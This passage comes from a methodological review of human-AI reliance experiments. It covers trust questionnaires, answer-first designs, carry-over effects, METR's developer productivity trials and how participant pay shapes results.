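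Expected accuracy explains this pattern better than demand effects do. If feelings drive prices, an algorithm that only processes numbers should predict them badly, and learning that algorithms can understand emotions should restore some confidence. If prices depend on numbers, that ability is irrelevant, and the text on human-like abilities made no difference in that case. Participants who merely took the text as a hint to favour algorithms would have relied on them more in both cases.

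The experiment kept the task the same but changed what participants were told about it. A person who relies less on an algorithm after reading that intuition drives prices may be drawing a sensible conclusion from that information, so the experiment doesn't show a dislike of algorithms unrelated to their accuracy.

*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* tested framing with Facebook ads. The people who saw them did not know they were in a study, so they could not have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted. According to Boston University's summary of the paper, one version simply offered dating advice from an algorithm. The other also said research shows that "objective, quantifiable data" offer the best basis for choosing a partner. More people clicked on the second version. The added sentence both makes dating sound objective and claims that the method works, so either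 could have attracted the clicks. Facebook may also have shown the two versions to different kinds of people, since advertising systems tend to show ads to those most likely to click.

Later results are mixed. Guidi and colleagues' ranking, with insurance first and relationships last, fits the idea that people prefer algorithms for objective tasks. But Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no general preference for human answers in a preregistered experiment that included both objective and subjective questions about economics. Participants read and evaluated the answers themselves, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. A label probably matters less when people can judge the answer directly than when they have to decide in advance whom to consult.

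Both experiments used tasks that were actually different, so they provide little evidence on whether describing the same task differently, as in the test with the stock index, would again halve reliance.

Antoniou also separates two reasons for avoiding algorithms, which correspond roughly to expectations and standards. People may believe an algorithm is less capable, or they may dislike choosing one even when it is equally good. Better evidence about accuracy should reduce the first kind of aversion but not the second. Castelo and colleagues found that such evidence was less convincing for tasks people saw as subjective. They attribute this to doubts about whether the algorithm can do the task, but a dislike of using algorithms for something personal would produce much the same result.

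### An instruction to be sceptical

If hints from the researcher strongly influenced reliance, telling people outright to be careful should change their decisions. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this with 131 people, who either classified geometric shapes or judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated fakes. Participants first classified 216 images alone. At least a day later, they classified 216 images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90 percent of the time at first, fell in steps to 45 percent, and then returned to 90 percent.

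One group read that the AI had done very well in a test, that it might still make some mistakes, and that they should use its advice. The other group read the same text, and also that the AI's mistakes can be obvious to people and that human intuition is useful for spotting them. This second group was told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The most accurate participants won a bonus (€40 in the laboratory).

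Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a score for how well people tell two categories apart, where 0 is no better than guessing. RAIR and RSR in the table are calculated from the pooled decisions of everyone in a group, using the answers from the first session as people's first answers.

| | Told to be sceptical | Not told to be sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in d′ with advice | 0.85 | 0.89 |
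| Accepted right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| RAIR | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| RSR | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Peters and Scharlau overstate their result when they write in the abstract that the instruction "does not improve but rather worsens" performance. The intervals for the two improvements overlap almost entirely (0.78 to 0.93 and 0.82 to 0.95), and later in the paper they write that the instruction led to no change, with a small tendency towards harm. The clearest sign of harm is that sceptical participants gained slightly less from right advice (0.13 less on the d′ scale), while any protection from wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. The results also varied between the four versions of the experiment, and the instruction seemed to help in only one.

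Reported trust did not clearly differ between the groups either. It was 0.17 points higher without the sceptical instruction, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.46. After the advice got worse, trust rose according to the paper's abstract but fell according to its results section.

The experiment suggests that demand effects have little influence on decisions when participants can earn money for accuracy. An explicit request to be careful lowered acceptance of wrong advice by less than 2 percentage points, even though it is a much stronger hint than the word "understands" in a product description. Demand effects could still influence questionnaire answers, or decisions in studies with fixed pay. They might help explain why mentioning human experts in the Vienna experiment raised reliance on the first apartment only under fixed pay.

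Peters and Scharlau's comparison may understate how much a warning can help. Both groups read that the AI was very good and that they should use it, which works against asking them to be sceptical. The warning also came before a long series of decisions, during which people could forget it or form their own view of the AI. And telling people to look for mistakes doesn't help them recognize mistakes, especially when a fake photograph looks real.

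To test directly for demand effects, researchers could tell one group that they expect people to follow the AI and another that they expect people to resist it, without giving any information about its accuracy. The difference between the groups would show how much such hints can change a result. If it were smaller than the effect of a new description, demand could not fully explain that effect.

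Chatbots commonly display a warning that their answers may be wrong, but Peters and Scharlau doubt that a single warning changes how people use them. They cite one experiment in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to the chatbot's answers, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout reduced overreliance.

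## How the trust question is asked and when the first answer is taken

Like the description of the AI, the wording of the trust questions can change a study's results, and so can asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's. The most widely used trust questionnaire usually merges trust and distrust into one score, although the two can change separately. In one experiment, people accepted more wrong advice when they had to answer first.

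### Twelve statements about a system

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) set out the questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force. A journal version followed in 2000. The questionnaire has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", express distrust. The other seven, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable", express trust. Many researchers reverse the first five ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 into one score.

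Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because ratings of the two were almost perfectly negatively correlated (about −0.95). But HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of their questionnaire, points out that they had tested single words and later turned them into statements without reporting how. It is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. One of the seven trust statements is "I am familiar with the system", which a person could rate highly for a system she knows is bad.

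Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot gave answers such as "the sky has the color brown", and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The researchers then compared whether one underlying attitude or two better explained the pattern of answers.

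| Measure of fit | Acceptable value | One attitude | Trust and distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

The assumption that the questionnaire measures a single attitude failed all three tests. Assuming two attitudes did much better but still failed the third, so the questionnaire has problems that splitting the score does not solve.

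Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70 in this study. Much of that comes from the videos, which pushed the two scores in opposite directions. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. This weaker correlation is more relevant to framing experiments, which usually compare people who see the same AI.

The separation may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. If some people give high numbers to every statement and others give low ones, trust and distrust will look less opposed than they are. Scharowski and colleagues take the stronger relationship of positive feelings with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17) as a sign of two distinct attitudes, but the same habit could explain it. They acknowledge that mixing positive and negative statements can produce two factors by itself. If the way people answer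 were the whole explanation, a single score would be better, because reversing five of the statements cancels out much of the habit. Reporting trust and distrust separately is still safer, because readers can combine the two scores themselves but can't recover them from a single score.

People in the study rated the car videos as much riskier than the chatbot videos (64 against 27 out of 100), but their trust, averaged over the good and bad systems, was only 0.2 points lower for the cars. Cars and chatbots differ in more than risk, but the result shows that a large difference in perceived risk need not produce a large difference in reported trust.

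### When one total hides a change

In a hypothetical experiment, two groups rate the same medical AI. One group reads only a plain description, while the other also reads that the AI did better than specialists in a test and that its rare mistakes can be fatal.

| | Plain description | With the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the seven trust statements | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Average rating of the five distrust statements | 3.0 | 4.4 |
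| Total after reversing distrust | 7 × 4.0 + 5 × 5.0 = 53 | 7 × 5.0 + 5 × 3.6 = 53 |

The added text raised trust by 1 point and distrust by 1.4 points, but the total was 53 out of 84 in both groups. A researcher who looked only at the total would report that the text had no effect. This could easily happen in an experiment on stakes, because a story that makes an AI sound important may make it sound both capable and dangerous.

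A single score works well enough when a change is large and moves trust and distrust in opposite directions. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the same questionnaire in two studies of 270 people each, who read about an AI that performed well or badly, or that acted with more or less integrity. The combined score differed between the good and bad versions by at least 1.5 standard deviations in every comparison. The paper concludes that the questionnaire is valid and reliable, although its analysis also found two factors. This conflicts less with Scharowski and colleagues' conclusion than it appears to, because almost any sensible question would distinguish a good system from one that plainly fails. The framing experiments in the previous section were designed to detect much smaller differences.

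The scores may also be too high. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original questionnaire is skewed towards positive ratings, and that researchers had used it unaltered in at least 100 reports. One possible cause is its fixed order, with all the distrust statements first. Researchers could test this by shuffling the statements. A skew that affects everyone equally does little harm to a comparison between two groups. It matters more when a researcher reads an average of 5 out of 7 as proof of trust in an AI, or when scores are already so high that a new description of the AI can hardly raise them.

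Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the trust questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Even this small edit could change a score, because in a study by Langer and colleagues, people trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" in a story about evaluating an employee.

Changing the questionnaire may change what a study measures. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the Jian questionnaire with one adapted from Madsen and Gregor's work and concluded that they measure different things. Two studies can therefore produce different results about "trust" because their questionnaires measure different attitudes.

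### Does answering first make people more careful?

Researchers also choose when to take the first answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, argue that one-step designs, which show the advice beside the question, can produce artificially high overreliance because they give crowd workers little reason to engage with the task. In their experiment, 400 people answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar before seeing a chatbot's advice. The researchers paid for right answers both before and after the advice, which discourages people from rushing the first answer because they know help is coming. People in the Vienna experiment seem to have rushed theirs for that reason.

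Critics of two-step designs reply that people become attached to an answer once they have given it, so these designs make reliance look too low. Both arguments predict that people will accept wrong advice less often when they answer first. They differ on correct advice, which people should accept if answering first makes them more engaged but resist if it makes them attached to their answer. Bo and colleagues used only a two-step design, so their experiment does not test either argument.

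Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, compared the designs directly and found the opposite of what both arguments predict. They analysed data from 298 people who imagined working in a university's student support office. Each person judged from grades and personal data whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of them. About half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the rest gave their own answer before seeing it. About half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction. Everyone earned £3 however well they did, and nobody got feedback until the end.

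People who answered first accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions (p = 0.001). Their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high, by the published estimate. At that ratio, someone who would accept 40 percent of wrong predictions in the one-step design would accept about 51 percent in the two-step design. People who answered first also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall, though this result was borderline (p = 0.06). All participants saw the same four wrong predictions, so other cases might give a different result.

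Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought hard about a student were more open to the AI's suggestion. Another possibility is that people who answer first can see how often the AI agrees with them. If it has just agreed with several of their judgments, they may be more willing to change their answer when it disagrees. People in the one-step design have no recorded answers to compare with the AI's.

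The choice of design had no overall effect on reported trust, but the effect of explanations seemed to depend on the design. With explanations, trust averaged 3.34 out of 5 in the two-step design and 3.09 in the one-step design. Without them, the averages were 3.20 and 3.25. Spillner and colleagues report this interaction as significant (p < 0.01) after adjusting for participants' knowledge and experience. The raw averages give weaker evidence (p of about 0.04), so the result needs repeating before anyone uses it to explain why studies of explanations disagree.

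Earlier comparisons mostly found the opposite. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which a two-step design reduced overreliance more than an explanation did, and another in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they answered first. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, a study of deepfakes, found that the timing of advice made no difference to performance.

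### Sticking to a first answer

The best evidence on attachment to a first answer comes from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). In its last experiment, 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In one condition, the verdict of an AI that was right on 92.5 percent of pairs appeared with the photographs. In another, people answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. Everyone worked under both conditions and also without advice.

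People who had answered first switched in only 43.6 percent of disagreements, although the published figures imply that the AI was right in about 64 percent of them. They were good at choosing when to switch, so attachment to their first answers may not explain the low rate. They gave up about 59 percent of their wrong answers and only about 16 percent of their right ones (a RAIR of 0.59 and an RSR of 0.84). Their final accuracy was 93.2 percent, slightly better than if they had always followed the AI.

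Answering first reduced overreliance only if one excludes the mistakes people made before seeing the AI's advice. When the AI's verdict appeared immediately, people gave the same wrong answer as the AI on about 28 percent of the pairs it got wrong. When they answered first, they switched to its wrong answer on 12 percent of such pairs, but on another 26 percent they had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. Their final answer therefore matched the AI's mistake on 38 percent of these pairs, ten points more than in the other condition.

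Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In this experiment, that conclusion depends on comparing all the pairs in one condition with only the disputed pairs in the other. Disputed pairs are harder, so people would probably agree with the AI less on them however it presented its advice. Across all pairs, people who answered first ended up agreeing with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. This matches what Spillner and colleagues found and gives little support to the idea that two-step designs make reliance look too low. However, each participant saw only three wrong verdicts per condition, and people who agreed with a wrong verdict never got a chance to reconsider.

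The timing of the first answer may also help explain why pay had opposite effects in different experiments. Pay reduced acceptance of wrong AI answers in the maze and film-question experiments, where people could see the AI's answer before giving their own. It came with more reliance in the apartment and invented-illness experiments, where people answered first. The tasks also differed, so separating these explanations would take an experiment that varied both pay and the timing of the first answer on the same task.

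### What people bring from the previous condition

When each person in an experiment goes through several conditions, the first can change how they behave in the second. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, which recorded 7,200 decisions, about a third of any difference in people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy carried over from one task to the next.

If one person finishes a first task believing that the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and another finishes a different task believing that it is right 40 percent of the time, their estimates will be 12 to 16 points apart when they start the same second task. Success at one task is some evidence about how the same system will do at another, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict when they say that a rational user would start afresh with each task. But even if the carry-over is sensible, it means that a response in the second condition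 is partly a response to the first.

Researchers usually randomize the order of the conditions so that no condition always comes last. This does not correct for carry-over that is stronger in one direction. In an invented experiment, people who saw only one pay level would accept 60 percent of wrong advice at low pay and 40 percent at high pay. When people see both levels, those who start with high pay check carefully, discover that the AI makes mistakes, and then accept only 50 percent at low pay. Those who start with low pay notice few mistakes, so they still accept 40 percent when the pay rises. Averaged over both orders, acceptance is 55 percent at low pay and 40 percent at high pay, a difference of 15 points instead of the true 20.

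Carry-over of this kind could have made the effects of pay look smaller in the maze and later hotel-review experiments, while the contrast between pay rules could have made those effects look larger. Comparing only the first condition each person saw would avoid carry-over but would discard much of the data. Biswas and colleagues gave feedback after each answer, and beliefs probably carry over less in experiments without it.

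### Stand-ins for a real decision

A proxy task replaces the decision that researchers care about with something easier to study. For example, researchers who want to know whether an AI's explanation helps people decide well may instead ask them to predict the AI's answer from it. Buçinca and colleagues gave an early warning about such tasks in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). Spillner and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that people's ratings did not predict performance.

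Many researchers now measure decisions as well as ratings. All 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis measured behaviour, and 20 also asked people for their impressions. Collecting both shows when they differ. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with an explanation of that answer. Accuracy rose when they saw the answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. Researchers who measured only confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanation improved performance. However, the group was small, and because the explanation always came last, some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the puzzle a third time.

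Tests of trust questionnaires still rely on substitutes for real use of AI. Scharowski and colleagues had participants watch videos of other people interacting with AI. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, people read a short description of a system and said whether they would follow its recommendations. With trust scores included, the analysis explained more than 70 percent of the variation in these intentions. This is unsurprising, because people rated their trust in an imaginary system and then immediately rated their willingness to use it. The result does not show that the questionnaire can predict what people would do with real advice and something to lose.

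### Why trust and reliance move apart

Spillner and colleagues found that reported trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, and the same correlation with how often they switched to its answer. They conclude that trust and reliance are distinct, which is probably right, but the correlation with switching understates the link. Each person in the two-step group disagreed with the AI on only about six students, so chance had a large effect on individual switching rates. If chance accounts for half the variation in those rates, a reasonable estimate for so few decisions, the underlying correlation is about 0.35. That is still well below the 0.5 to 0.7 that researchers usually expect from two measures of the same thing.

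Agreement rates also include the decisions on which people already agreed with the AI. If m is the share of first answers that already match the AI's, and s is the share of disagreements in which people switch, then

$$\text{agreement} = m + (1 - m)\,s$$

Participants agreed with the AI in 73.3 percent of decisions, and those who answered before seeing its advice switched to its answer in 34.7 percent of disagreements. These figures imply that participants' own answers already matched the AI's in about 59 percent of decisions, which accounts for roughly four fifths of the agreement. There is no particular reason to expect a trust questionnaire to predict that part, since the advice could not have affected it.

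Trust may also be linked to reliance mainly when it is unusually high or low. Srinivasan (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Participants underrelied on the AI more when their trust was very low and overrelied on it more when their trust was very high. A questionnaire could then identify people at risk of misusing an AI but be of little use for the majority in between. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of earlier studies, found that reliance did not consistently change to match a fall in reported trust.

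Reliance depends on how people compare the AI with themselves, but the usual questionnaires measure only their views of the AI. In the student experiment, people who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it about as much as everyone else. They may have doubted themselves as much as they doubted the AI. Biswas and colleagues measured both self-confidence and beliefs about the AI, but they are inconsistent about whether self-confidence affected reliance. In their abstract, they report that more confident people relied on the AI less when beliefs about it were equal, but in their introduction they report no such effect.

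Stakes can change how much people rely on an AI without changing how much they trust it, even when people act sensibly. On the cost-benefit account, higher pay can lead a person to solve a problem herself instead of accepting the AI's answer. She then relies on the AI less, but has learned nothing about it that would change her answers to a trust questionnaire.

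## Programmers with and without AI tools: pay and the choice of tasks

Most experiments so far used short tasks that the researchers chose. Skilled workers often choose their own tasks, and some now refuse to do them without AI. This makes it hard to measure how much AI helps them, because a trial can compare work with and without AI only on tasks that people are willing to do either way.

### A coin flip for every task

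*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it would not help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

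The main measure was the time developers reported spending on each task, including time spent on changes after another programmer reviewed the code. For tasks with both screen recordings and reported times, the two gave almost the same result. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
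| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The tools are now long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about programming today. The developers also badly misjudged how AI affected their own work, and that finding remains relevant. Even after finishing, they thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had slowed them down.

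That misjudgment is more certain than the slowdown. The 95 percent interval for the measured change runs from +2 to +39 percent. A method that allows for differences between developers gave a somewhat wider interval that might include zero. But even no change would be far from the 20 percent saving that developers reported.

Developers were better at judging which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they expected smaller savings.

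The experiment itself may have caused some of the slowdown. Several developers said that taking part led them to use AI more than was productive, which resembles a demand effect. Becker and colleagues are inconsistent about how much this mattered. In one place they describe the slowdown as similar for developers who overused AI and those who used it normally, and in another as greater for those who experimented with AI or used it as much as possible.

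### Pay by the hour or by the task

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Becker and colleagues decided against a bonus for each completed task, because developers might have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered their standards to finish sooner.

Hourly pay gives people no financial reason to be quick. Suppose a task takes 2 hours without AI and 1.5 hours with it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
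|---|---|---|
| $150 an hour | $300 | $225 |
| $300 per task | $300 ($150 an hour) | $300 ($200 an hour) |

If the developer is paid by the hour, using AI means she earns $75 less for the task, unless she fills the half hour she saves with other paid work. If she is paid per task, she earns the same amount with or without AI, and using it saves her half an hour.

Hourly pay biases the comparison only if it affects tasks with AI and tasks without AI differently. If it makes every task take 10 percent longer, the percentage difference between the two stays the same. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person on hourly pay can choose an easier but slower method without losing money. Hourly pay might therefore have added to the slowdown.

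But paying per task might not have prevented this. The developers believed AI made them faster, so a reward for speed might have led them to use it more. Becker and colleagues expected hourly pay to have little effect beyond encouraging people to take part, but they did not test another pay scheme.

### Faster, but by how much?

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a similar design, but paid only $50 an hour. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) why they no longer considered the results reliable.

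METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18 percent among the returning developers (interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent among new developers (interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

There is better evidence that the effect of AI had changed since the first trial. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives p-values for the difference from the first trial's result of about 0.02 for the returning developers and 0.03 for the new ones. Better tools may not be the only reason, because the new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where AI may be more useful.

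METR suspects that the true time savings were larger than it measured. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

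### How withheld tasks hide a speed-up

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take her 2 hours without AI. AI cuts the time to 1.8 hours on six of them and to 0.8 hours on the other four. The table compares the total hours with and without AI for the tasks she submits.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14 | 30% |
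| All but two of those AI helps most | 16 | 12.4 | 22.5% |
| Only the six AI helps least | 12 | 10.8 | 10% |

If AI saves a programmer 30 percent of her time but she withholds the four tasks on which it helps most, a trial would measure a saving of only 10 percent. Using a coin flip to decide which tasks she does with AI does not correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks she submits.

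If 40 percent of developers withheld those four tasks and everyone else submitted all ten, the trial would measure a saving of about 24 percent. The bias could even make a speed-up look like a slowdown. If the six less suitable tasks took 2.2 hours each with AI instead of 1.8, AI would still save 18 percent of the time across all ten tasks, but a trial with only those six would show a 10 percent slowdown.

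This probably doesn't explain the slowdown in the first trial. Developers in that trial submitted many tasks on which they expected AI to save at least a third of their time. During recruitment, none of them raised concerns about working without AI, though one said afterward that having to do so made them unlikely to join a similar study.

The example also assumes that developers know which tasks AI would speed up most. The first trial gives some support for this, since AI did better on the tasks where developers expected it to help more. But Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subsets of tasks.

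### What a pay cut does to the choice of tasks

Lower pay can make people withhold more tasks even if their opinion of AI stays the same. Suppose a developer plans to do a task anyway, and that it takes t hours with AI and s hours more without it. If she submits it to the trial, she has an even chance of losing access to AI, so she expects to work t + s/2 hours, all of them paid at an hourly rate w. If she values her time at v an hour, submitting the task is worthwhile when

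$$w\left(t + \frac{s}{2}\right) > v\,\frac{s}{2}$$

The left side is her expected pay, and the right side is the cost of the extra time she expects to spend. For example, a developer might value her time at $100 an hour.

| Task | Expected pay at $150 an hour | Expected pay at $50 an hour | Cost of expected extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours with AI, 20 without | $1,650 | $550 | $900 |
| 1.5 hours with AI, 2 without | $262.50 | $87.50 | $25 |

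Suppose a programmer would submit two tasks to a study that pays $150 an hour. If the study paid $50 an hour, she would withhold the task on which AI helps far more and submit only the other. A pay cut can therefore lower the measured benefit of AI without changing how useful AI is.

Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks the lower pay rate contributed to the problem, but that the main cause was that developers expected more from AI than before. The trial cannot separate the two causes because the pay and the tools changed together and no group received the old rate.

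### Measurements and suspicions

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped these developers up, and unfinished tasks are another reason to think so. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the longest tasks, the completed ones would make work without AI look faster than it was.

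Other problems could bias the results in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Counting all the waiting time would make AI look slower than counting only the time they spent working on the task. Some also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so tasks that took the same time may not have produced comparable work.

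METR has not measured how much larger the true effect was. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement since early 2025, and bases its belief that developers had become faster partly on conversations with them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the new data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". That is a reasonable guess given the likely bias, but the measured results alone do not establish it.

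### Asking people how much faster they are

A survey avoids the problem of making people work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers and researchers, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, which would mean a task takes 67 percent less time.

That is far more than either group saved in the second trial, but the survey asked different people about newer tools. The survey's question about speed can also cover tasks people would never have done without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building the dashboard by hand would have taken much longer, but it may not matter much to her project.

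METR therefore also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. It asked how long the same valuable work would have taken without AI, and what fraction of its value people could have produced without AI. METR had intended these two questions to be equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably.

The answers may also depend on what people have read. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that its staff knew about the first trial and lowered their estimates to allow for overconfidence. They may have corrected a real error or overcorrected, and they may also do work that benefits less from AI.

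In the first trial, developers' estimates after the work were 39 percentage points too favourable to AI. That error was measured among 16 people using older tools on projects they knew well, so subtracting 39 points from the survey answers would not correct them. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of two respondents' work, and is confident that both overstated the gain.

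Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also over-represent those with strong views about AI. A survey doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but its results still depend on who chooses to answer.

### Giving everyone the same task

METR also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none. This would remove developers' reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might take part if they risked having to work entirely without AI. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more of them to accept that risk.

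A newer METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, instead gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means giving an AI model further training. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

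Participants could not withhold tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot measures how much better one model is than another, so its result cannot be compared with the earlier estimates of 18 and 4 percent. METR also chose the task, and the newer model's advantage could be larger or smaller on other work.

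## Designing and reporting a fair test of an AI assistant

METR published its hourly rates and explained why it paid by the hour. Researchers who test AI advice on crowd workers often explain much less. *Incentive-Tuning*, by Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, reviewed 97 crowd-work studies of AI-assisted decisions, published up to November 2023. Of these, 83 reported a base payment and 52 reported a bonus, including 47 that reported both. (The review counts 41 with base pay alone, but its other figures imply 36.) Eight papers did not mention incentives.

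Most researchers set base pay by rule of thumb and gave no reason for the amount. A few cited a minimum wage, a platform's recommendation or a pilot study of how long the task took. Researchers rarely explained bonus amounts, which varied widely. One team paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65 percent of answers right, and another paid 5 cents for each correct label.

Only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results, and only five described how the researchers explained the pay rule to participants.

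### Five steps for choosing the pay

Kaur and colleagues propose the Incentive-Tuning Framework, in which researchers first write down what the pay is for. The pay might be meant to raise accuracy, imitate the stakes of a real decision or keep people attentive, and a scheme that suits one purpose can undermine another. In one study they discuss, people judged how harmful a machine's decisions about hate speech were. The researchers wanted honest opinions, so a bonus for "right" answers would have distorted them. Kaur and colleagues suggest a flat bonus for passing questions that test whether people understood the instructions.

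The second step is to set base pay by considering fair wages, the task's difficulty, the skill it needs and what similar studies paid. A pilot study can show whether people find the amount fair. Kaur and colleagues consider paying more for harder tasks, so that low motivation can't explain a drop in accuracy on them. But this would confound pay with difficulty. It is safer to pay the same for every task, or to vary pay and difficulty independently.

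Researchers then choose the bonus's maximum, what it rewards and how performance turns into money. In a trip-planning study, participants earned £8 an hour plus 20 pence for each accurate answer. They earned £8.44 an hour on average, so the bonus seems to have added only 5 or 6 percent to their pay. Kaur and colleagues considered paying extra for right answers when the AI was wrong, which would discourage blind copying. They decided against it because the study was meant to measure how people rely on AI, and the bonus would have paid participants to rely on it appropriately. Holstein and colleagues' bonus for working alone has the same problem when the aim is to measure reliance, though it makes sense for an employer who wants to change behaviour.

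The fourth step is to ask participants whether the pay was fair and motivated them. The last step is to discuss in the paper whether the scheme worked and what side effects it had. Kaur and colleagues provide a reporting template with blanks for the purpose, the base rate and its justification, the maximum bonus, the performance measure, the payment formula, and average and median pay.

The template would make studies easier to compare, but nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves them. The template also leaves out how much one more right answer was worth to a typical participant. Haduong and Smith could have filled in every blank for their $2 bonus without revealing that most participants had probably lost all of it after a few errors.

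### What participants must know before they can be wrong

Researchers often describe participants' decisions as flawed when the participants had no way to work out the best decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that participants need to know which answers they can give, what outcomes are possible, how the researcher will score their answers, and enough about the odds to choose well. The paper appeared in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

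A review of 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021 found that in 39, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best answer in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. Fourteen paid participants a flat rate, and only seven used the same rule to pay participants and to judge their decisions.

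In one of their invented examples, participants see an election forecast, decide whether to vote, and earn money if their candidate wins. Voting costs nothing, and the researchers simulate the result without counting the participant's vote. Participants therefore earn the same whether or not they vote. Neither choice is wrong, so the researchers can't conclude that one way of displaying the forecast leads to better decisions.

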